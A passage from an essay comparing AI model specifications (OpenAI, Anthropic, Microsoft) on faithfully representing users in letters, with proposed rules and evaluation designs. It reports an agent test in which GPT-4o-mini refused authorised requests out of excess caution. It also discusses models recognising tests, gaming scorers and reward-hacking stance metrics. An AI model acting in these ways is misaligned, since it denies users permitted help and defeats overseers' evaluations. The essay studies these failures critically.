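The Spec also has a new section on using memories, files and earlier conversations. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* ("OpenAI's Model Spec now regulates remembering"), explains that GPT must distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. It shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. An inferred preference also may not override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. If the tenant asked for a gentle letter to her grandmother last month, GPT shouldn't assume she wants a gentle letter to her landlord now.

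But GPT should also carry over preferences and corrections so users don't have to repeat them. If the tenant has said that by "professional" she always means "without threats", GPT should remember that. The two rules are compatible, but GPT has to judge whether she was describing one letter or all of them.

Details that are appropriate in a private conversation may not be appropriate in a letter. In the Spec's example, a woman has told GPT that she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a letter to her colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

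Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't show the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy example supports his criticism, because hardly anyone would defend revealing the pregnancy. A harder case would be a tenant who mentions that the cold makes her asthma worse, then asks the assistant to write her landlord the most persuasive letter possible. Her asthma may be the best reason for the landlord to act quickly, but she may not want him to know about it.

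Under the Spec, GPT should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, so it could ask the user before mentioning her asthma. Including a case like hers would still have shown how far GPT may go when asked to be persuasive. The lava cake example is more useful than the pregnancy one because both obvious responses to it are wrong. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck, so it may add harder cases.

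### Taking a side

By default, GPT should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but according to Newsroom America, GPT shouldn't infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. This rule suits a tenant who asks whether rent control works, but it suits her letter to a councillor less well because she wants the letter to argue her case.

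The man who wants the council to reject a homeless shelter has stated his side, so GPT can argue it without guessing. If a user asks only for "a letter about rent control", GPT could write an even-handed letter, but that may not be useful to her. GPT would do better to ask which side she is on than to infer it from her complaints about her own rent.

OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, which predates the October revision, explains why a model should help with requests that some people think are wrong. Although OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for its users on a very large scale. Wendel objected similarly to lawyers who withhold lawful help because of their private morals.

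Anthropic needs a further argument, because it holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people hold themselves to, one that rules out even white lies. If writing an argument counted as asserting it, Claude could write the man's letter only if it agreed with him.

Claude's constitution distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a first-person claim that something is true. An assertion is performative when both parties know that it doesn't directly express the speaker's own views. A user who asks Claude for a persuasive essay knows that the result isn't a statement of Claude's beliefs, so Claude isn't lying even if it would reject the essay's conclusion.

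In Goffman's terms, Claude is the author of the man's letter and the man is its principal. The opinions in the letter don't deceive the council, because the council will attribute them to the man, who holds them.

The constitution also allows Claude to add a caveat that an essay doesn't reflect its considered views. Such a caveat would do no harm in a note to the man, but if Claude put it in the letter to be open about its own views, the council would take it for the man's doubt and his position would seem softer than it is.

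### The person on the other side

Anthropic's constitution calls someone in the landlord's position a non-principal. In its translation example, Claude works for the person who wanted the translation, and the other speaker is a non-principal. Claude should still use good judgment about a non-principal's interests and wellbeing. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests.

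Claude could therefore ask for £200 on the tenant's behalf without revealing that she would accept £120, but it could not falsely tell the landlord that she has found another flat. "She won't accept less than £200" is a harder case. If Claude knows she would take less, the claim is false, and the constitution has no explicit exception for bargaining like the one lawyers have. Claude could defend the claim as performative only if the landlord also knew the conventions of haggling.

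OpenAI protects the landlord mainly through the value of care. Under this value, GPT should recognise that its work affects the user, the people who appear in a task and those who rely on the result. It should also follow the social and professional norms of the situation. When several reasonable approaches fit those norms and the user is likely to want to compare them, GPT should briefly explain the important trade-offs.

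This leaves GPT to decide which profession's norms are relevant. Lawyers may bluff about what a client will accept, court interpreters may not change anything, and speechwriters may keep their role hidden. None of these norms clearly applies to a tenant's letter to her landlord. If GPT followed the lawyer's norm, it could overstate the lowest amount she would accept, but if it followed the interpreter's, it couldn't correct her tone even if she asked.

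Under a separate principle, GPT needs explicit and specific permission before its actions have side effects (unintended or incidental results) that harm other people more than social norms allow. OpenAI has moved this principle from Root to User level. Mowshowitz regrets the move, although he consulted an AI model and its answer was that the move made no practical difference, given what users could already do. Either way, the user can permit harm to someone else, so the landlord's main protection is the Root rules, which no user can waive. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on using the Root rules to prevent violations of the law and exposure of private information.

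Microsoft's draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task if the only way to finish is to work around the rules. An assistant that followed this ranking could not justify promising the landlord that the tenant will stay just to secure his £200. But human control doesn't guarantee accurate wording, since a model could stop whenever the tenant told it to and still write "a little while" when she had said nine days.

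### Four cases

The table shows how the documents apply to four things the tenant's assistant might do. It could drop her deadline without telling her, or turn "I am unhappy" into "This is unacceptable" when she hasn't asked for a firmer tone. It could write "three weeks" because she asks it to, or phone the landlord without saying it is an AI.

| Case | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Microsoft's draft rules on human control |
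|---|---|---|---|
| Silent softening | Settled if the reason is predicted regret: GPT may raise it but not decide for her. Otherwise left to judgment | Settled if Claude holds back deliberately: it must be open about it | Not addressed |
| Added force | Left to judgment about her intent | Left to judgment about her intent | Not addressed |
| Falsehood to the landlord | Settled if it would break the law. Otherwise left to judgment about harm and norms | Settled: Claude should not deceive him for her | Not addressed |
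| Undisclosed AI speaker | Left to judgment about honesty and norms | Settled if he sincerely asks: Claude may not deny it. Otherwise left to judgment | Not addressed |

Anthropic's specification comes closest to a direct rule against softening a user's message without telling them. Claude should be open about declining all or part of a task, though it need not always give its reasons. It may not hand over a "watered-down" result while pretending to have done its best. So if Claude leaves out the tenant's deadline because it disapproves of ultimatums, it must tell her that the deadline is missing.

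But a model can also soften a letter without deliberately holding anything back, for example by changing "nine days" to "a little while" because polite letters often sound like that. Anthropic's rule on openness covers concealment, and OpenAI's angry-email passage covers paternalism. Neither reliably covers softening caused by a misreading of how firmly the user spoke, so the tenant depends on the broader instructions to be faithful and helpful.

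Those broader instructions also have to cover cases where the assistant makes a user's message more forceful. Anthropic wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and OpenAI wants GPT to distinguish what users said from what it inferred. Both principles weigh against strengthening the tenant's complaint unasked, but a request to "make it more effective" could reasonably permit it. OpenAI's angry email example involves a user who may be going too far, whereas in Liu and colleagues' tests the models went too far.

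Claude wouldn't be lying to the tenant if it drafted the false "three weeks" sentence for her to send. Both of them know that the sentence is false and that Claude isn't vouching for it, so under Anthropic's distinction it is a performative assertion, not a sincere one. The constitution's honesty rules concern Claude's own assertions, and it leaves helping with someone else's deception to Claude's wider values and its concern about harm. Those values include a professional standard against deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf, so Claude should still refuse.

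If Claude tells the landlord "three weeks" over the phone, its own honesty is also at stake, because the landlord doesn't know the figure is a performance and will take it as a factual claim. Drafting the false sentence breaks one standard, and saying it aloud breaks a second, stricter one. Claude would refuse the tenant either way, but its refusal to draft the sentence depends more on its judgment about the harm.

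A false claim meant to get money out of the landlord could be fraud, and the tenant can't waive the Root rule in OpenAI's Spec against breaking the law. A smaller lie, such as an excuse for missing the engineer's visit, may be legal, in which case GPT would have to decide whether the norms of the situation rule it out.

Claude may not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, so if the landlord asks, "Am I talking to a real person?", it can't say yes. Even if he doesn't ask, Claude must avoid creating false impressions, so it couldn't complain about its journey to work or, like the agent in Project Deal, blame a slow reply on moving house.

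The constitution is less clear about whether Claude should introduce itself as an AI before anyone asks. Accounts of OpenAI's new Spec describe no specific rule either, so GPT would have to rely on honesty and on what people expect from a phone call. Most people still expect a fluent caller to be human, which is a good reason to tell the landlord at the start. In the European Union, the AI Act already requires this.

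## Turning the professional norms into rules and tests for models

Current specifications leave most decisions about softening or strengthening a user's message to the model's judgment. A developer that wanted firmer guidance could borrow it from the professions, whose rules already cover most of the choices an assistant makes when writing a user's letter to a landlord.

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) explains that the principles in OpenAI's Model Spec may set hard boundaries, supply defaults for unstated preferences, or help a model decide grey areas. Of the six clauses below, those on falsehood and refusal are hard boundaries, and the rest are defaults that the user can change.

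| Clause | Professional source | Default | Who may override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the audience nothing you know to be false | Model Rule 4.1; section 7.01 of the Restatement | Leave the claim out | Nobody |
| If you won't write something, tell the user | Barristers' duty to explain why they stop acting | Name the missing part and give a reason | Nobody, but you may withhold details that would help someone do harm |
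| Keep the direction and strength of the user's stance | Section 8.09; court interpreters' duty of accuracy | Keep hedges, demands and threats | The user |
| Put disagreement to the user, not into the text | Model Rule 2.1 | Give one private warning, then write what the user wants | The user |
| Ask before making a new commitment | Sections 2.01 and 2.02 | Point it out in a draft; ask before sending | The user, by setting limits in advance |
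| Tell the user about changes to their position | Section 8.11; the knowledge that ratification requires | Put a short note above the draft | The user, for kinds of change they have already described |

The assistant should work through the table from top to bottom. It deals with falsehoods first because nobody can permit them, and it tells the user whenever it leaves one out. It then works out the user's position, which it needs to know to tell whether it disagrees or has added a commitment. It writes the note last, after it has finished making changes.

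A company that builds an app on the model can narrow the assistant's work but can't override any of these clauses. For example, if a school told its assistant to keep pupils' letters polite, the assistant would decline to write an insult and tell the pupil so, instead of quietly replacing it.

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already describe how a model ranks instructions from different sources. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* lists this ranking alongside the model's principles, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt.

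### A resignation letter that accuses a manager

Suppose a bookkeeper tells an assistant, "Write my resignation letter to the directors. My last day is 30 June. I'm going because my manager has been fiddling her expenses for years, and they should know. Make it strong." The assistant asks how he knows. He says he found three restaurant receipts from days in March when the office calendar showed she was on holiday, and a colleague told him the rest.

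The assistant doesn't know that the accusation is false, so it has no reason to refuse under the clause on falsehood. But the directors would assume that he had seen years of false claims, when he has seen only three receipts, which might have an innocent explanation. She may have met a client during her holiday, or the calendar may be wrong. The letter would be a half-truth unless it included what he found.

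He is sure she is cheating the company. "I have some concerns about expenses procedures" would leave out that accusation. "I believe she has made false claims" is also weaker than what he said, but it keeps the accusation and presents it as his conclusion. The assistant can propose this second wording if it points out the change.

The assistant should also warn him that an accusation in a resignation letter stays on file, and that the manager could sue him if the accusation is wrong. It should tell him that he could resign in two lines and report the receipts separately, which may give him better legal protection in some countries.

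The assistant shouldn't add a promise to help with an investigation or a threat to call the police, since he has mentioned neither. He has chosen a last day, but he may not have checked his notice period. The assistant could write:

> I am resigning, and my last day will be 30 June. I am leaving because I believe my manager has been making false expense claims. Her March expenses include three restaurant receipts from days when the office calendar shows her on holiday.

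It could put this note above the draft:

> I wrote "I believe" because the receipts may have another explanation. I left out "for years" because you have only your colleague's word for it. I added the receipts so the directors can see what you found. Does your contract let you leave on 30 June? Your manager could sue if the accusation is wrong, so you may prefer to send a two-line resignation and report the receipts separately.

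The receipts also help to make the letter strong, because directors will find them harder to dismiss than an insult.

He might reply, "Take out 'I believe'. I know she did it." The assistant can make the change, because it has already warned him and the directors can weigh his certainty against the receipts in the next sentence. If he also had the receipts removed, the directors would assume he has better evidence than he does. The assistant should openly decline to state the accusation as fact without them, and offer to restore "I believe".

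None of the six clauses protects the manager, who is neither the user nor the audience. The specification's general rules on harm have to protect her, for instance by stopping the assistant from helping the user send the accusation to all her clients.

### Fixed rules or judgment

Anthropic has moved from fixed rules towards judgment. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes the company's 2023 constitution as a set of short, rigid rules for choosing between responses, drawn from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current constitution relies more on broad values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that rules are predictable but "can lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly", while judgment can adapt to new situations. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial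 AI* likewise calls for good judgment in situations that a model's instructions don't address.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an experiment that compared models given fairly detailed constitutions with models given a single general principle, roughly to do what is "good for humanity". The general principle worked surprisingly well, but specific principles gave more control over the behaviour they covered.

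A model has to interpret a general principle using its training data. If a developer tells it only to "represent the user faithfully", it may default to what it learned a good letter looks like. It could then write the same overconfident opinion pieces and overcautious scientific papers as before.

Legal systems also have to combine rules with judgment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys three ways law could guide AI systems. Developers could require a system to comply with legal rules, teach it to interpret instructions as lawyers interpret statutes, or model its role on legal relationships such as agency. The paper notes, for example, that agency law sometimes requires agents to ask the principal for clarification.

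Legal interpretation would help an assistant understand the bookkeeper's instruction to "Make it strong". Read literally, the phrase might call for harsher adjectives. A judge who considered its purpose would see that the bookkeeper wants the directors to take the matter seriously, and would probably favour evidence over insults.

Courts also refine rules by deciding cases. Kolt and colleagues observe that specifications are growing longer but still explain a principle such as fairness with only a few brief scenarios. A developer could publish the bookkeeper's letter as a precedent, with the reasons for each change. The model could then reason from it when helping a parent who accuses a teacher, or a nurse who suspects a colleague.

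Obeying the law isn't enough to make an assistant faithful. Turning an angry letter into a mild one is usually lawful, so a model could misrepresent its users without breaking any law. Kolt and colleagues treat legal compliance as a lower bound, and note that applying the law too strictly can sometimes be unjust. They value law partly because democratic institutions make it in public, whereas companies write their own specifications. Professional norms have only some of this advantage, since lawyers play a large part in writing their own rules.

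In guidance published by the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, Kembery and colleagues offer developers a taxonomy of specifications and advice on writing and implementing them. They also identify eight open problems in specifying safe and desirable behaviour. While these problems remain open, developers should make a rule rigid only when they have a strong reason to.

One reason to use fixed rules for falsehoods, hidden refusals and undisclosed changes of position is that the person a mistake would harm can't see it. A landlord can't tell that "three weeks" is false, and a tenant may not notice that the assistant left out her deadline. Judgment is safer for tone, emphasis and the timing of advice, because the user can read the draft and object. When the assistant is speaking live, nobody can object in time, so the rule on new commitments should also be fixed.

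Fixed rules will sometimes give silly results. Suppose a user is planning a surprise party and wants the assistant to tell her sister that they are going out for a quiet dinner. The clause on falsehood forbids this, though hardly anyone would call it wrong. A developer could add an exception for harmless deceptions, but users with worse motives would claim it too, and the assistant often couldn't tell the difference. Without the exception, this user faces only a minor inconvenience, since she can type the sentence herself.

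### Testing the clauses and the models

Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should report how closely their models follow a specification and what they do to ensure it. The specification itself needs testing first. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave twelve models scenarios in which principles conflicted, and found contradictions and ambiguities in existing specifications by looking at where the models diverged. The bookkeeper's letter would make a good scenario. If some models write the bare accusation and others write about "concerns", the clause on stance probably needs a clearer example.

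A test of whether an assistant's letters preserve users' stances should start from users' own messages, not from labels such as "agree". Testers could show the original message to one group of people and the assistant's letter to another, then ask both groups what the writer wants, how strongly, and what the writer will do next. Differences between their answers would show what the assistant had changed. With Liu and colleagues' method, testers can weight stances by how common they are among real users and count a reversal as worse than a small change in strength.

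Even this would miss changes that build up along a chain, as when the landlord's assistant summarises the tenant's letter and another assistant rewrites the summary for a contractor. Liu and colleagues propose modelling such sequences as Markov chains, in which each step depends only on the one before. If every step preserved "agree" with GPT-5.4's probability of .147, about 2% of messages that began at "agree" (.147 × .147) would stay moderate through two steps.

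Liu and colleagues also suggest using the stance preservation rate as a reward in training. This could backfire if the model that reads the letters mistakes moderate disagreement for strong disagreement, as GPT-5.4 did. A writing model trained on its ratings would learn to express disagreement too weakly for human readers. The writing model could also get a perfect score by copying the user's message word for word.

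Testers could pair the bookkeeper's request with one from a manager who accuses her bookkeeper based on the same three receipts. Both people are sure they are right and want a strong letter. The testers would then check whether the assistant adds "I believe" to only one letter, or warns only one person about being sued.

An assistant can treat two users equally and still represent them unfaithfully if it softens both letters. Some differences in treatment are also justified. A manager's accusation could get the bookkeeper fired, for example, so it may call for different advice. In training, the easiest way to close a gap between two letters is to make the better one worse. Testers should therefore score each letter against what its user asked for before comparing the two.

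**Unannounced changes.** A person or a separate model compares the user's request with the draft and lists every change to the facts, stance, reasons, tone, demands and commitments. The tester then checks whether the assistant's note mentions each one. Suppose a draft makes five such changes, and the note mentions three of them along with nine punctuation corrections. The assistant has announced 60% of the changes that matter, but those three make up only a quarter of the items in its note.

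Testers need both figures because a model rewarded only for announcing changes would learn to list everything, and users would stop reading, while one rewarded only for short notes would leave things out. The comparison can't show which changes matter to a particular user, and it may miss an omission if the request was vague.

To test whether an assistant deceives its audience, the tester gives it a fact for a letter, such as nine days without heating, then has simulated users press for something else. Some users should ask outright for "three weeks". Others should say "Do whatever it takes", since people in Köbis and colleagues' experiments cheated more when they could set a goal without mentioning a lie. Afterwards, readers who have seen only the letter report what they believe about the heating. If the letter led them to believe something the assistant knew was false, the assistant has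 failed, even if each sentence was literally true.

This test can't detect a falsehood that the user told the assistant as fact. It could also teach a model to avoid finding things out, because an assistant that never asks how long the heating has been off can't knowingly misstate it. A model could also pass by telling the landlord everything, including that the tenant has nowhere else to go. Each deception test should therefore include facts the assistant needs to ask about and secrets it needs to keep.

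Kolt and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to game benchmarks, and they want outsiders to scrutinise developers' tests and run their own. They also cite evidence that AI systems can recognise a safety test. A model may write a faithful letter when it recognises a test but not when a tenant asks for one, so testers should also examine ordinary conversations, with users' permission.

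### Loyal Agent Evals

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, presents a test of whether an AI agent keeps specific promises to its user. Greenwood first reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that no provider expressly accepted an agent's duties. Greenwood proposes a contract that defines each duty by behaviour an outsider can observe. Loyalty, for example, becomes a promise not to let a seller's commission influence a recommendation without disclosing it.

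Two documents set the standard. A sample contract lists the provider's duties to act, be loyal, take care, obey, disclose, and give the user a chance to confirm or correct a transaction. A separate file records what a particular user has authorised, including spending limits, approved sellers and excluded products. Greenwood put instructions based on both documents into GPT-4o-mini's system prompt and gave it 47 scenarios, 40 involving consumers and seven businesses.

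Seven automatic scorers then checked the replies for specific behaviours. Separately, GPT-4o-mini extracted features of each reply, such as whether it disclosed a conflict of interest, and GPT-4o judged how well the reply matched an expected answer. The table shows the main results, excluding scenarios where a check did not apply.

| Check | Consumer scenarios passed | Business scenarios passed |
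|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's overall judgment | 33 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Gave the user a chance to confirm or correct | 40 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Kept sellers' payments from influencing advice | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Respected websites' machine-readable terms | 4 of 4 | – |
| Put the law before company policy | – | 3 of 3 |
| Negotiated properly with another party's fiduciary | – | 1 of 1 |

All seven failures in the overall judgment were refusals of requests that Greenwood considered authorised. When a user asked for the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, the model replied that it could only carry out transactions with particular sellers. It gave a similar reason for not recommending a restaurant. The user's file restricted purchases, not information, but the model apparently took its long list of duties as a reason to decline when in doubt.

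One of the expected answers is debatable. When a user asked for a credit report on John Doe to give to a bank, the model refused on privacy grounds. Greenwood expected it to produce the report with care, but many people would agree with the refusal.

The perfect score for confirmation also means less than it appears to, because the scorer can pass a reply for containing a phrase such as "Please confirm". It even passed refusals that involved no transaction. A model trained on this check could learn to end every message with the phrase. Greenwood had corrected a similar flaw in other scorers, which had passed the model for avoiding conflicts of interest in scenarios that contained none.

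Greenwood acknowledges that the business sample is small, that the scenarios don't represent ordinary use, and that nobody has measured how much the judge's scores vary between runs. The judge may also share blind spots with the model it assesses. The test doesn't cover long conversations or attempts to manipulate the agent, and it used a prompted model instead of a finished product. GPT-4o-mini is now several generations old.

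None of the scorers checks whether a message preserves the user's stance, so an agent could pass them all and still drop the tenant's "probably". The authorisation file would be useful for her, however, because it could allow the assistant to arrange a repair and ask for £200 but forbid it to promise that she will stay.

Clauses like the six above could lead to similar refusals, because a model given several rules about what not to write may stop writing firm letters altogether. Greenwood recommends pairing cautious instructions with an explicit duty to act and examples of authorised work. A specification should likewise include examples of blunt letters the assistant ought to write.

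### Where the comparison with professionals fails

An assistant has no professional licence to lose, so its honesty rule should be stricter than a lawyer's and should not allow bluffing when the assistant chooses the words. Developers can lose customers and lawsuits over a model that lies, and they can retrain it, but only if somebody notices the deception. A landlord who believes an assistant's false claim that an offer is final will probably never find out. If published tests come to detect such bluffs reliably, the case for a stricter rule will be weaker.

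Lawyers can ask for documents and interview witnesses, while an assistant often has only the user's story. If assistants had to follow the barristers' rule against alleging fraud without reasonably credible material, the bookkeeper might get no help until he had proved his case to an assistant that couldn't examine the receipts. The norm should be looser for a letter in the user's own name, provided the letter doesn't hide how little evidence supports the accusation, and stricter when the assistant speaks in its own voice. On the phone, the assistant should say "He tells me he found three receipts", not "She made three false claims".

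The manager could reasonably object to this looser rule, because a barrister's caution protects people from baseless accusations and an assistant can write a hundred such accusations in an afternoon. The directors can at least question the bookkeeper and check the receipts before they act, but strangers who read an accusation online can't, so the assistant should ask for better evidence before it helps to publish one.

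An assistant may also be unable to consult the user. Agency law is lenient towards a human agent who guesses reasonably in that position, but assistants should follow a stricter norm when an action is hard to undo. If the bookkeeper has gone to bed and the assistant still doesn't know his notice period, it should not send the letter.

However, an assistant that stops at every doubt is of little use, as GPT-4o-mini's refusals suggest. The norm can be looser for steps the user can easily reverse. If the tenant has asked for a repair and an engineer offers a visit she can cancel for free, the assistant should accept it and tell her.

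The hardest difference to overcome is that the assistant works under a company's instructions. Instead of promising undivided loyalty, developers should make the narrower promise that no company may secretly change what users appear to say.

Some may object that this requires too little of companies. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* would apply the duty of loyalty to the software and its operator together, so that a trusted organisation backs the agent. Greenwood points out that companies selling software to law firms already accept limited duties as agents, because their customers need them to protect confidential information. Companies could offer similar terms to everyone, but Greenwood expects them to do so voluntarily and for a fee, so many users would go without. The narrower promise should therefore apply to every user, including those who pay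 nothing.

Suppose the bookkeeper's employer supplies the assistant. The company that will receive the accusation can then instruct the assistant and may be able to read the conversation. He can't count on the confidentiality he would have with a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), which Greenwood summarises, a federal court refused to protect materials that a defendant had prepared with Claude on his own initiative. Another court that year did protect AI-assisted materials prepared by someone without a lawyer, so the law is unsettled. Before he says any more about the receipts, the assistant should tell him that his employer provides it and may see what he writes, so that he can decide whether to write the letter somewhere else.
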